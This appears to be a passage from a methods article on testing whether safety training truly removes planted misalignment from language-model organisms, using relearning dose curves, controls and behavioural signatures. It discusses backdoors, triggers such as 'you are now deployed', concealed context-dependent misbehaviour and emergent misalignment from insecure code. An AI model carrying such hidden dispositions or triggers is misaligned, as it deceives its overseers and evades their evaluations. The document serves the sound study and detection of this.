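| 0 to 100,000 examples, linear | 1.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 to 10,000 examples, logarithmic | 9.3 points | 3.9 points |

The two organisms tie in the first row only because I chose the plateau to make them tie. A longer dose range reduces the leftward shift's advantage, because the shifted curve and the control are almost the same height beyond 10,000 examples and the extra range dilutes the early gap. A logarithmic axis gives more weight to low doses, where a shift is most visible. An area therefore means little without its dose range and axis scale. *Two-Step Transfer Learning Improves Deep Learning–Based Drug Response Prediction in Small Datasets* drew on areas from three sets of cell cultures with different dose ranges and fitting methods, and used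 them only to rank the cultures.

On a logarithmic axis, the area between parallel curves has a simple interpretation. The horizontal distance between the curves is log10(dose ratio) at every height, so over a range that takes in both flat ends the area, before dividing by the range, is

(plateau − floor) × log10(dose ratio)

For the shifted organism this is 40 × 0.602, or about 24. The undivided area from 100 to 10,000 examples, a range of two tenfold steps, is only 2 × 9.3, or about 19, because parts of the gap lie below and above that range.

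### Retraining on insecure code

He and colleagues published enough numbers to calculate these areas for real organisms. They misaligned GPT-OSS-20B with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried several kinds of safety training on it. Ordinary fine-tuning used 500 questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. Self-recognition training used pairs of news summaries, one by the organism and one by a baseline model, and taught the organism to pick out its own. They used only 500 articles for the self-recognition training, while the method's inventors used about 10,000, so the result may understate how well the method works.

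PEARL, the paper's own method, first samples 50 answers from the organism to each of the 500 safety questions and keeps those that a judge model marks as misaligned, about six per question. In the version compared here, the organism then trains on the safe answers for one pass as a warm-up. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the organism answers each question from the beginning and also continues two of the kept answers, each cut off at a random point within the first 40 tokens. It writes eight continuations from each starting point. The judge scores only the new text, and training favours continuations that score above their group's average. A comparison arm used the same reinforcement learning without the cut-off answers.

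He and colleagues then retrained each model on the insecure code in one run per seed, saving copies along the way. The dataset had only 6,000 examples, so a dose of 18,000 means three passes through it. At each dose, the model wrote 100 answers to each of eight questions, and the table gives the percentage that the judge scored below 30 for alignment, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages with the trapezoid rule.

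| Model | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | Average | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 24.21 | 26.52 | 20.1 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 11.41 | 14.82 | 10.6 | −9.5 |
| Self-recognition | 5.23 | 14.12 | 19.92 | 23.52 | 25.68 | 20.3 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 6.28 | 5.5 | −14.6 |
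| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.5 | −18.6 |

The first row is the model that the paper labels "Base", which the first section identified as the clean control.

PEARL has no dose ratio at 5%, 10% or any higher rate the control reached, but the area between its curve and the control's can still be calculated. A model that never misbehaved would have a gap of −20.1, so PEARL's −18.6 is close to the lowest possible value. Entering 18,000 as the dose PEARL needs would understate that dose, as with any censored dose. *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies* criticises a comparison of two drug databases for replacing high values with the top concentration tested in one of them. The replacement affected up to 98% of the values for some drugs and made the databases seem to agree better than they did.

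Removal can't take an organism below the clean control, so the negative gaps presumably come from a general resistance to insecure code.

### Curves that cross

The organism with ordinary fine-tuning starts 2.4 points above the control and is 6.1 points below it by 2,000 examples. With linear interpolation between the measured points, the curves cross at about 560 examples, so the dose ratio depends on the misalignment rate at which the curves are compared. The organism reaches 4% misalignment after about 100 examples and the control after about 430, a ratio of more than 4. Both reach 5% between 600 and 700 examples. The control reaches 13.3% after 2,000 examples and the organism after about 15,300, a ratio of 0.13, which is a large rightward shift. The estimate of 15,300 is rough because the organism's curve rises so slowly there that an error of one percentage point in the rate moves the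 dose by about 1,800 examples.

The area between the curves has a similar problem. Over roughly the first 1,100 examples, the early positive gap and the later negative one cancel, so the area is about zero. An experimenter who stopped there could have reported that the organism and the control respond alike.

In medicine, survival curves show the share of patients still alive over time. The signed area between two such curves up to a cut-off date is the difference in average survival up to that date, and *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that its sign may change if the curves cross. In *Comparative Efficacy of Adagrasib and Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutant NSCLC*, which compares two lung cancer drugs, sotorasib was slightly ahead on overall survival with a cut-off at 6 or 12 months and adagrasib was slightly ahead at 18, though none of the differences was statistically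 significant.

The self-recognition organism has a near-zero area for a different reason. At each of the four non-zero doses, its gap to the control is smaller than one point and less than half its standard error. Nearly all of its +0.2 area comes from the 3.8-point gap at zero dose, which gets only an eighteenth of the total weight because the next dose is just 2,000 examples away. That gap is more than six times its standard error, so the organism was still more misaligned than the control when retraining began, but the area barely reflects this.

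The average alignment scores show the loss more clearly. At zero dose, the control scored 83 and the self-recognition organism scored 63, no better than the 66 it scored before safety training. By 12,000 examples the organism scored higher than the control, but averaged over the whole range, it scored 55.8 and the control 56.9.

Taking the absolute size of each gap would keep positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but it would also count noise as a difference. With this much variation between seeds, two identical models would show an average absolute gap of one to two points. It is better to keep the sign, report the zero-dose gap separately, and state where the curves cross.

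### The floor and the axis

Some researchers subtract the baseline before calculating an area. *Potential Antiviral Options against SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, for instance, uses both the plain area and a baseline-subtracted version. For elicitation curves, the subtracted area measures how much misbehaviour the probe adds rather than how much the model misbehaves overall. Subtracting each model's zero-dose rate changes the self-recognition organism's gap from +0.2 to −3.6. The organism then appears more resistant than the control because it misbehaved more at zero dose.

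Subtracting the floor can be misleading, as another organism in the study shows. He et al. applied gradient ascent to this organism's own misaligned answers, after which it was misaligned 32.1% of the time. Retraining it on insecure code lowered the rate to 12.7% at 2,000 examples, before it rose to 23.1%. Subtracting the 32.1% floor gives an average of −13.9 points, which makes insecure code look like a treatment for misalignment. The subtraction also gives any error in the zero-dose rate full weight in the average, instead of one-eighteenth.

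A logarithmic axis cannot include a dose of zero. If we use log(1 + dose) instead, the interval from 0 to 2,000 examples takes up 78% of the axis, so it gets most of the weight even though it has no measurements inside it. The gaps are then −3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and +1.8 for self-recognition. If we leave out the zero dose and use a logarithmic axis from 2,000 to 18,000, the gaps are −9.3 and +0.3.

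### The error of an area

Campling et al., in *Chemosensitivity testing of small cell lung cancer using the MTT assay*, calculated the area with the trapezoid rule over the same concentrations for every drug. They estimated its spread from the curves formed by every combination of the four measurements at each concentration. This works if measurements at different concentrations are independent. Because measurements of checkpoints from the same retraining run are related, the experimenter should instead calculate one area per run and measure the spread across runs.

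The choice matters for the self-recognition organism. Based on the published standard deviations, its gap of +0.2 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the doses vary independently and 2.1 if each run stays high or low across all doses. For ordinary fine-tuning, the gap of −9.5 points is about five standard errors from zero even under the second assumption.

### Other judges and learning rates

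GPT-4o-mini graded the answers behind these rates and also supplied the rewards for PEARL's training, so He and colleagues had three other models grade the answers. PEARL's rate stayed below 1.5% with all three, while the curves for the control and the organism with ordinary fine-tuning changed considerably. These results include a dose of 500 examples, which the main table lacks.

| Judge | Control at 500 | Organism at 500 | Control at 18,000 | Organism at 18,000 | Area |
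|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0% | 15.1% | 30.3% | 13.3% | −10.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.6% | 13.9% | 31.5% | 17.1% | −9.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.0% | 19.8% | 29.1% | 13.3% | −14.8 |

The organism was relapsing much faster than the control at 500 examples when Qwen3-30B was the judge, but not when Qwen3-235B was. The area between the curves for these two judges is still within about a point of each other's and of GPT-4o-mini's −9.5, because the first 500 examples make up less than 3% of the range. The area is stable here because it gives little weight to the doses where a surviving disposition would be easiest to find. Nemotron's control curve rises to 48%, falls to 23% at 12,000 examples and rises again, so no S-shaped curve would fit it.

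The scoring rule could also flatten the curves. GPT-4o-mini's instructions let it label an answer as unrelated code or as a refusal. He and colleagues score these labels as 50 and 80, neither of which counts as misaligned. Insecure-code training can make a model answer ordinary questions with code, and if it does so increasingly often, its curve would appear to level off.

They also varied the learning rate of the retraining from a quarter to five times the original. The ranking of the methods mostly held, but in the separate hint-following experiment, every method did much worse after 2,000 examples at the highest rate, and the ranking changed. The sweep covered five safety-trained organisms and no control, so we can't tell from it how the gap to the control depends on learning rate.

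The hint-following experiment has no control curve. After 2,000 examples, the organism trained by ordinary fine-tuning followed hints 35.5% of the time, the one fine-tuned on recovery from bad openings 35.4%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning 36.3%. PEARL's rate was 21.8%. The first three rates may be similar because those organisms retained the same amount of the disposition, or because 2,000 examples teach almost any model to follow hints. Telling these explanations apart would require retraining the unmodified model, which already followed hints 26.1% of the time, on the same examples.

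### Why curves converge

The gap between two curves in percentage points shrinks near a ceiling even when the gap in log-odds stays constant, but curves can also meet far below any ceiling. With renewed fine-tuning, this usually happens because the fine-tuning itself trains the behaviour into the models. Suppose each batch of bad data closes the same fraction of the distance between a model's current rate of the behaviour and the rate the data would eventually produce. Two models that start at different rates then approach the same rate, and the gap between them shrinks by that fraction with each batch.

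If a gap of 3.8 points halves with every 1,000 examples, it falls below 1 point after 2,000 examples and below 0.1 after 6,000. The area would be about 2 points over the first 2,000 examples and 0.3 over 18,000. Once the curves have met, doubling the dose range halves the area. The self-recognition organism has similar areas, 2.3 points over the first 2,000 examples and 0.2 over 18,000. Its published doses are too sparse to test whether its gap shrinks this way.

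*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. The paper studies methods for removing backdoors and tests each one on models that never had a backdoor. With ordinary fine-tuning, final accuracy depended more on the fine-tuning than on the starting point. Four backdoor-free models whose accuracies had differed by up to 3.07 points ended up less than a point apart. Another method left them 3.26 points apart, so experimenters have to measure convergence rather than assume it.

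*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example in language models. The researchers gave each of four open chat models six kinds of training meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. The models had not been trained to misbehave beforehand, so the study compares safety-trained controls with clean controls. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, at three learning rates, and tested 21 saved copies from each run. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making a harmful request.

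In all 72 runs with a defended model, the final score was higher than the score at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. The scores at the last dose were too close to tell which models had received extra safety training, or which kind. Not every model converged under the same recipe. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's score at or below 0.069 throughout. That model started out less capable (0.425 on a mixture of ability tests, against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr), so its low harmfulness may partly reflect lower capability. Each run used a single seed.

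Fine-tuning can also make models score alike by damaging both of them. *When the World Lies* (2026) fine-tuned two world models, learned simulations that an agent uses to choose its actions. One had a backdoor that made the agent fail when a trigger appeared, and the other was a clean control. After gentle fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoored model's agent earned 952 points without the trigger and 17 with it, while the control's agent earned about 955 either way. With a learning rate 30 times higher and little data, all four scores were between 43 and 59. The backdoor no longer made a difference because neither agent could do the task.

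*Distance Is Not Enough* reports the same kind of agreement in unlearning. One optimiser, Adafactor, ruined the general ability of every model tested, including the reference model that had never seen the forgotten material.

### Recognising a saturating dose

The best check is whether the probe can still distinguish the untreated organism from the clean control. If those two respond alike at some dose, a safety-trained organism that had kept its whole disposition would also match the control there. Trials meant to show that a new drug is as good as an old one face the same problem, since two drugs also look equally good in a trial that could not have detected either one's benefit. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, which a guideline quoted by EFSPI (2024), a federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, defines as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a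 less effective or ineffective one.

The untreated organism in the insecure-code experiment misbehaved 29.5% of the time. He and colleagues give no retraining curve for it, but more of the same data would probably not change that rate much. The next table shows the gap between that rate and the control's. The last column is the smallest gap that three runs of each model would have an 80% chance of detecting, if both varied as much as the control did. With so few runs, the true smallest detectable gaps are somewhat larger.

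| Examples | Control | Room above the control | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 16.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 6,000 | 19.1% | 10.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 12,000 | 24.2% | 5.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 18,000 | 26.5% | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |

At 18,000 examples, the experiment could not reliably have distinguished an untouched organism from a clean control, because the organism was itself made with three passes through the same 6,000 examples. The control at the top dose is therefore close to being a second organism. The self-recognition organism's agreement with the control is more informative at 2,000 examples, where a full disposition would have been obvious. Even there, the gap of 0.8 points has a standard error of 1.7, so the organism may still have a modest remnant of the disposition.

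A dose too high to reveal a trace of the disposition can still be useful for measuring resistance. At 18,000 examples, the organism with ordinary fine-tuning was 11.7 points below the control and PEARL was 24.9 points below. Those gaps are real differences between models, but a trace of the disposition would put a model above the control.

He and colleagues also gave several of the safety-trained organisms a sham dose of 6,000 examples of mathematical and programming reasoning. Misalignment in the organism with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the others stayed below 1%. The content of the insecure code therefore raised the rates, at least up to that dose. The clean control received no sham dose. With one, the experimenter could have subtracted each model's sham curve from its real one before calculating the area. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* does this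 at a single dose, subtracting the scores of a model trained on secure code, because some scores, such as hallucination, rise with any fine-tuning.

Curves that match on one set of questions can also differ on another. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight when its instructions mentioned coding. A curve measured without those instructions could match the control's at every dose.

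### Fixing the range beforehand

The area depends heavily on the range of doses it covers, so the experimenter should fix that range before seeing the safety-trained organism's curve. In survival analysis, researchers typically set the cut-off in advance from knowledge of the subject, according to *Causal effect estimation on restricted mean survival time under case-cohort design*. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a proof that the usual large-sample approximation remains valid, under mild conditions, when the data determine the cut-off, but a large-sample result offers little assurance with three training runs per model.

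For model organisms, the pilot described earlier on the clean control and the untreated organism can set the upper limit of the dose range. The range should end at the highest dose where the untreated organism still misbehaves at least 10 percentage points more often than the control, and both models still answer coherently and keep their general ability. That margin should be at least twice the smallest gap the experiment can detect, so a noisier experiment needs a larger one. The pilot should use different seeds from the main experiment.

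In the insecure-code experiment, this rule would end the range at 6,000 examples. The areas up to that point are −5.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, +1.3 for self-recognition and −12.0 for PEARL. Doses above 6,000 are still worth running as a separate measure of how much more training each model withstands.

The pilot should also decide where to place the doses within the range. He et al. retrained with 128 examples per update, so the control went from 1.5% to 13.3% misaligned in about 16 updates, and the main table has no measurement in between. Their repeat on Qwen3-8B skipped from 0 to 12,000 examples, by which point the curve was nearing its plateau of 13 to 14%. That grid runs to 30,000 examples, so a single straight line would cover 40% of the range used to compute the area. Doses of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples would have covered the part of the curve where a trace of the disposition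 could show, but at 128 examples per update the first dose is less than one update, so every model would need smaller batches.

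## What each pattern supports

If safety training removed the disposition, the safety-trained organism should respond to every probe like the safety-trained control. Any other pattern counts against complete removal unless something else explains it. Suppression and concealment are harder to test because each can produce several patterns. The table compares the safety-trained organism with the safety-trained control.

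| Pattern | Removal | Suppression | Concealment | Main rival explanation | Measurement to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves coincide | Predicted | Possible if the probe is too weak or too strong | Predicted if the probe lacks the trigger | The probe cannot detect the disposition | A deliberately suppressed organism; prompts with cues from the bad training |
| Parallel leftward shift | Not predicted | Predicted | Possible if the probe resembles the trigger | The organism learns anything faster | An arbitrary rule taught to both models |
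| Steeper slope | Not predicted | Possible | Possible if only high doses contain the trigger | The control's runs vary more in midpoint | A separate curve for every run |
| Higher plateau | Not predicted | Possible | Possible if the probe contains the trigger | General loss of refusal | Harmless questions scored separately |
| Rightward shift | Not predicted | Possible | Possible if the model recognises the test | Damaged capability | A neutral task; the probability of bad answers at zero dose |
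| Curves cross | Not predicted | Possible | Possible | Different rates at zero dose | Dose ratios at several rates |

### Curves that coincide

Coinciding curves are evidence of removal only if the probe could have detected a surviving disposition. Testing the untreated organism shows whether the probe detects a disposition at full strength, but a suppressed one may be harder to detect. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) describes a reference model for this case. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving the cities of 48 of those people. In some copies, this second training changed only the upper layers, so the lower layers kept whatever they held about the cities.

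When asked for the cities, these copies were almost indistinguishable from a model that had never learned them, with a separation of 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. Retraining separated them better, at 0.65 to 0.80. An experimenter can make a similar reference by giving an organism safety training in its upper layers only. If its curve also matches the control's, the probe can't distinguish suppression from removal. Freezing the lower half is only one way to hide a behaviour, so passing this test doesn't mean the probe would detect behaviours hidden in other ways.

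### A leftward shift from faster learning

An organism that learns everything faster will also relearn misbehaviour faster. Comparing it with the safety-trained control doesn't fully rule out general learning speed as the explanation, because the control never had the bad training, and earlier training can change how fast a model learns. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), two copies of a model earned rewards in a game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy then learned a new task faster, and the same happened with a larger model.

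Safety training by reinforcement learning could leave the two models learning at different speeds afterwards, even if it removed the disposition completely. A control that already behaves well earns nearly the same reward for every answer, while an organism's rewards vary with how badly it behaves. The model with more training can also be the slower learner, since *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that extra pretraining on general web text can make fine-tuning less effective.

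The arbitrary-rule test of Marosi and Antal measures general learning speed. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a control closer to the behaviour itself. Zhou trained three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B differently on a set of invented facts. One copy learned the correct answers, another saw the same names and answers without the links between them, and the third learned wrong answers to the same questions. Zhou then trained all three on about 3,000 other facts, and they partly forgot the first set.

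When Zhou taught the correct answers again, the copy that had once known them gained 0.18 nats more in log-odds over the first 16 updates than the copy that had seen no link. The copy that had been taught wrong answers had no advantage (−0.002), so practice with the questions doesn't explain the faster relearning. The equivalent control in an organism study is a second organism with the same amount of training in a different misbehaviour. If it learns the first organism's misbehaviour as quickly as the first organism relearns it, the leftward shift isn't specific to the disposition.

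Models that are not model organisms can also relapse quickly after safety training. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and the models rapidly returned to their baseline. A researcher who compares against a clean control that has had no safety training could mistake this rebound for a surviving disposition.

### Steeper curves and higher plateaus

Suppression can make a curve steeper if the probe has to undo it before restoring the behaviour. Suppose the control's curve has a floor of 0, a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 examples. Suppose also that the organism needs 300 examples to undo a suppression that the control doesn't have, and then a quarter of the control's dose to reach the same level of the behaviour.

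| Share of the plateau reached | Control | Safety-trained organism | Dose ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 examples | 328 examples | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1,000 examples | 550 examples | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9,000 examples | 2,550 examples | 3.5 |

Going from the top row to the bottom row takes an 81-fold increase in dose for the control and less than an eightfold increase for the organism. The curves cross at 400 examples. An experimenter who tested no higher doses would report a rightward shift, even though the organism had kept a fourfold advantage in relearning the behaviour.

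A higher plateau for the organism means that no dose made the control misbehave as often. One possible cause is that the bad training weakened refusal without making the model misaligned more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse had a 7% misalignment score, which came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, rather than from the test questions in general. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the refusal-trained version given the same fine-tuning.

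The experimenter can distinguish these effects by scoring responses to harmful requests and harmless questions separately. A model that has only lost its refusals will comply with more harmful requests but still give good advice on harmless questions. A model with a broader disposition will do worse on both.

The safety training may also have strengthened the misbehaviour, as consistency training often did with sycophancy in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. If the organism and the safety-trained control both have a higher plateau than the clean control, the safety training probably raised it. If only the organism does, the training may still have amplified a disposition that the organism already had. An untreated organism with a lower plateau would support that explanation.

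### Whether the organism's own behaviour returned

A probe can itself introduce the misbehaviour, as the persona vector did in the steering onset test. Kaleem avoided this by retraining on half of the forgotten people and measuring recovery on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers for the second half, so a model that had never learned them could only guess.

This design is harder to use with emergent misalignment, because misalignment spreads between subjects even in a model with no earlier bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the margin for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised it for financial questions by 11. Independently training three organisms also shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction. If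 bad financial data brings back bad medical advice in a safety-trained organism, it may also produce it in a clean control, and the answers may look much alike.

The organism therefore needs a signature, a feature of its misbehaviour that a clean control would almost never produce by chance. One organism in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers ordinary questions normally but includes a fact or comparison about whales whenever the prompt contains a particular code. The organisms in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) repeat a fixed hateful phrase on at least 94% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of prompts without it. If the first organism started mentioning whales after retraining on bad medical advice, that would be strong evidence that its original disposition had survived, whereas giving more bad medical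 advice would not be.

The signature also gives a rough estimate of how much of the misbehaviour the probe recovered and how much it taught. The experimenter applies the same probe, with no signature in its material, to the untreated organism, the safety-trained organism and the safety-trained control. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer then counts the misaligned answers that carry the signature. If s_U, s_S and s_C are the shares for the three models, then

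recovered share = (s_S − s_C) / (s_U − s_C)

Suppose the signature appears in 40% of the untreated organism's misaligned answers, 24% of the safety-trained organism's and 2% of the control's. Then about 58% of the safety-trained organism's misaligned answers are recovered behaviour. If the 24% comes from 50 independent answers, the interval around that 58% runs from about 27% to 89%, even without counting the error in the other two shares.

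The formula assumes that recovered answers carry the signature as often as they did before safety training. If safety training removed the phrasing but left the rest, the estimate is too low. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some hidden behaviours, left others wholly or partly in place, and rerouted others. A missing signature is therefore weaker evidence that a behaviour was removed than a recurring signature is that it survived.

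### Rightward shifts and damaged models

Removal can't explain why a safety-trained organism would need a higher dose than the safety-trained control, though the extra resistance may make the organism look especially safe. Safety training may instead have pushed the organism's bad answers far below the probability they have in a model that was never inclined to give them.

Kaleem found that every model trained to forget people's cities gave the correct city a lower probability than a model that had never learned them. In GPT-2, the correct city's mean log-probability was −9.0 for the model that had never learned the cities, and −33 and −36 for two models trained to forget them. Part of the drop was general damage, because the forgetting procedure also lowered the probability of the correct cities for people none of the models had learned about. The drop was 8 to 10 nats larger for the forgotten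 people than for those people. In Qwen3-0.6B, the other model tested, this difference was 13 to 32 nats.

The equivalent test for an organism is to compare, at zero dose, how probable its typical bad answers are in the organism and in the safety-trained control. If they are much less probable in the organism, safety training did not restore the state of a clean model, but the result does not show that the disposition survives.

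*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, recommends separating the size of an output from how well it discriminates between inputs, because a weak signal can still rank inputs correctly. An experimenter could therefore rank the test questions by the probability the safety-trained organism assigns to the misaligned answer. If this ranking is much closer to the untreated organism's ranking than the control's is, some of the old behaviour remains.

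Damaged capability can also cause a rightward shift, because a model that can't follow examples or learn from new data will respond less to the probe. Testing a neutral task at the same doses reveals this. Damage can distort the outcome measure as well. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone to try to stop a Qwen3-4B model organism from following planted hints, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell to 25.1%. Its hint-following rate was still 74.8%, but that rate counts only questions the model gets right without a hint, about 50 of the 200. After training on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, its accuracy rose to 50.8% and its hint-following rate fell to 5.2%. Data unrelated to the hints had repaired the model and almost eliminated the misbehaviour, so a curve starting from the damaged model would have fallen with dose.

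### Curves that start apart

Curves can cross when the organism starts above the control but then responds less to the probe, as happened with ordinary safety fine-tuning in the insecure-code experiment. The gap at zero dose may be a remnant of the disposition, but it also makes later gaps harder to interpret, because a model's starting level alone may affect how much it gains per step.

Zhou's copies also started relearning from different levels. The copy that had learned the correct answers was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead when relearning began, which is more than the 0.18 nats it later gained over the control. Zhou measured each copy's gain from its own starting point, then regressed the extra gain on the starting gap, with each fact as one data point. The estimated extra gain at a starting gap of zero was positive for all three seeds. With a model organism, each data point would be a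 test question. If few questions have a starting gap near zero, the estimate is an extrapolation.

Forcing the models to start at the same level does not solve the problem. Zhou also tried a harsher form of forgetting that narrowed the starting gap to about 0.09 nats, but only by reducing both copies to guessing. Relearning speeds measured from that point could not be used to infer what the copies had kept.

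### Misbehaviour behind a context

Concealment is the hardest case because the curve can stay flat at every tested dose while the model misbehaves on prompts outside the test. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat answers. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

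GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were framed as class material. The control models, trained on secure code, stayed near zero with or without that framing, which shows that the framing does not cause misalignment by itself.

The experiment most like safety training a model organism had a much smaller effect. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o gave 0.41% misaligned answers under the coding instruction, or about ten in 2,400 if the filters removed no answers. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about two times in three. The paper also describes a larger effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests,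 but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

Some of this dependence on context exists before any safety training. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), organisms trained on risky financial advice without any benign data gave misaligned answers 21 to 40% of the time with their trigger and 6 to 16% without it. For organisms trained on dangerous sports advice, the rates were 9 to 26% with the trigger and 1 to 3% without it.

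The trigger can also be hard to guess. *Conditional misalignment* tested inoculation prompting, in which the bad training data comes with an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. GPT-4.1 trained this way to adopt a Hitler persona almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, and nearly always did with it. The persona also appeared under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the one used in training. Under an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, the rate ranged from 0 to 90% across training runs.

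Prompts related to a backdoor's trigger may not elicit the hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a backdoored model for prompts related to its trigger, a deployment tag. The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model produce its hidden output.

In an organism study, the experimenter knows the bad training data and can repeat the curves for the organism and the controls with that data's subject matter, format and instructions in the prompt. Random contexts can supplement these cues but can't replace them. If 300 contexts drawn at random from a population reveal no misbehaviour, up to about 1% of contexts in that population could still trigger it (95% upper limit). This assumes that the test detects the misbehaviour whenever a context triggers it, but sampling a single answer per context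 will often miss it.

### When two probes disagree

Suppose an organism responds to questions about money by steering users towards an invented investment fund. After safety training, the organism and the safety-trained control each give bad advice 1% of the time. The experimenter probes both models with examples of generic bad financial advice that never mention the fund.

| Dose needed for 20% bad advice | Control | Safety-trained organism | Dose ratio |
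|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 32 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |

The prompt curve shifts right and the fine-tuning curve shifts left. Examples in the prompt test whether the model acts on what it reads, while fine-tuning tests how little its weights have to change before it misbehaves again. Because the two ratios measure different things, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would give 1 and misleadingly suggest that safety training removed the behavior.

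Published results show similar splits between tests. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuned models quickly relearned most suppressed grammar rules when retrained, but rarely used such rules to complete a sequence whose first half contained them. Kaleem found that, after either of two forgetting methods, simple classifiers could identify the forgotten cities from Qwen3's activations barely better than chance, but the models still relearned the cities faster than a model that had never known them. The evidence for faster relearning was weak for one method, with a separation of 0.58 to 0.61, and clear for the other, at 0.82. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so it is unclear how much of the weaker result is noise.

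Three further measurements could resolve the invented case. On a neutral task with examples in the prompt, both models need 8 examples, so the organism hasn't lost the ability to learn from context. On an arbitrary rule, the control needs 900 fine-tuning examples and the organism needs 600, so the organism's faster general learning explains a ratio of 1.5 and leaves a specific saving of 2.7. After fine-tuning to 20% bad advice, the organism recommends the invented fund in 60 of 200 bad answers and the control in none.

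The recommendations show that safety training did not remove the disposition, because the probe never mentioned the fund and the control never names it. The training made the disposition harder to elicit by prompting but left it easy to restore by fine-tuning. This organism is therefore safer than the control over the tested range when users can only write prompts, but less safe when they can change the weights.

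### Writing the claim

The claim should name the probe, the range of doses, the control, the outcome and the uncertainty. Suppose three pairs of runs in the invented case gave fine-tuning dose ratios of 3, 4 and 5.3, and the arbitrary rule gave 1.5 each time. A defensible report would read:

When fine-tuned on 60 to 4,000 examples, the safety-trained organism reached 20% bad advice with about a quarter as many examples as a control with the same safety training (dose ratio 4.0, 95% interval 2.0 to 8.2, three runs per model). Correcting for general learning speed reduced the ratio to 2.7 (1.3 to 5.4). The organism's own signature returned in 30% of its bad answers and in none of the control's. When 0 to 256 examples were given in the prompt instead, the organism needed four times as many as the control. The safety training suppressed the planted behaviour but did not remove it.

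The dose ratio depends on the control, so it matters which control is named. The speech model in *Lost but not erased* relearned its first language in 14.3% fewer steps than one control and 12.8% fewer than another that had also switched languages, giving dose ratios of about 1.17 and 1.15. The ratios from an organism's clean control and its safety-trained control can differ far more.

The report should also list every probe tried. If an experimenter runs five independent probes on models that don't differ and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 23%. The experimenter should choose the main probe in advance, or correct for the number of probes tried.

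When the curves coincide, you should report the largest trace of misalignment that the experiment could have missed. If the dose ratio is 1.05 with an interval of 0.8 to 1.4, you can rule out a ratio of 1.5 for the probe, contexts and dose range tested, provided the deliberately suppressed organism differed clearly from the control in the same experiment. You can't conclude that the safety training removed the misalignment, because a ratio of 1.3 is still possible and a trigger outside the tested contexts would not affect the curves.
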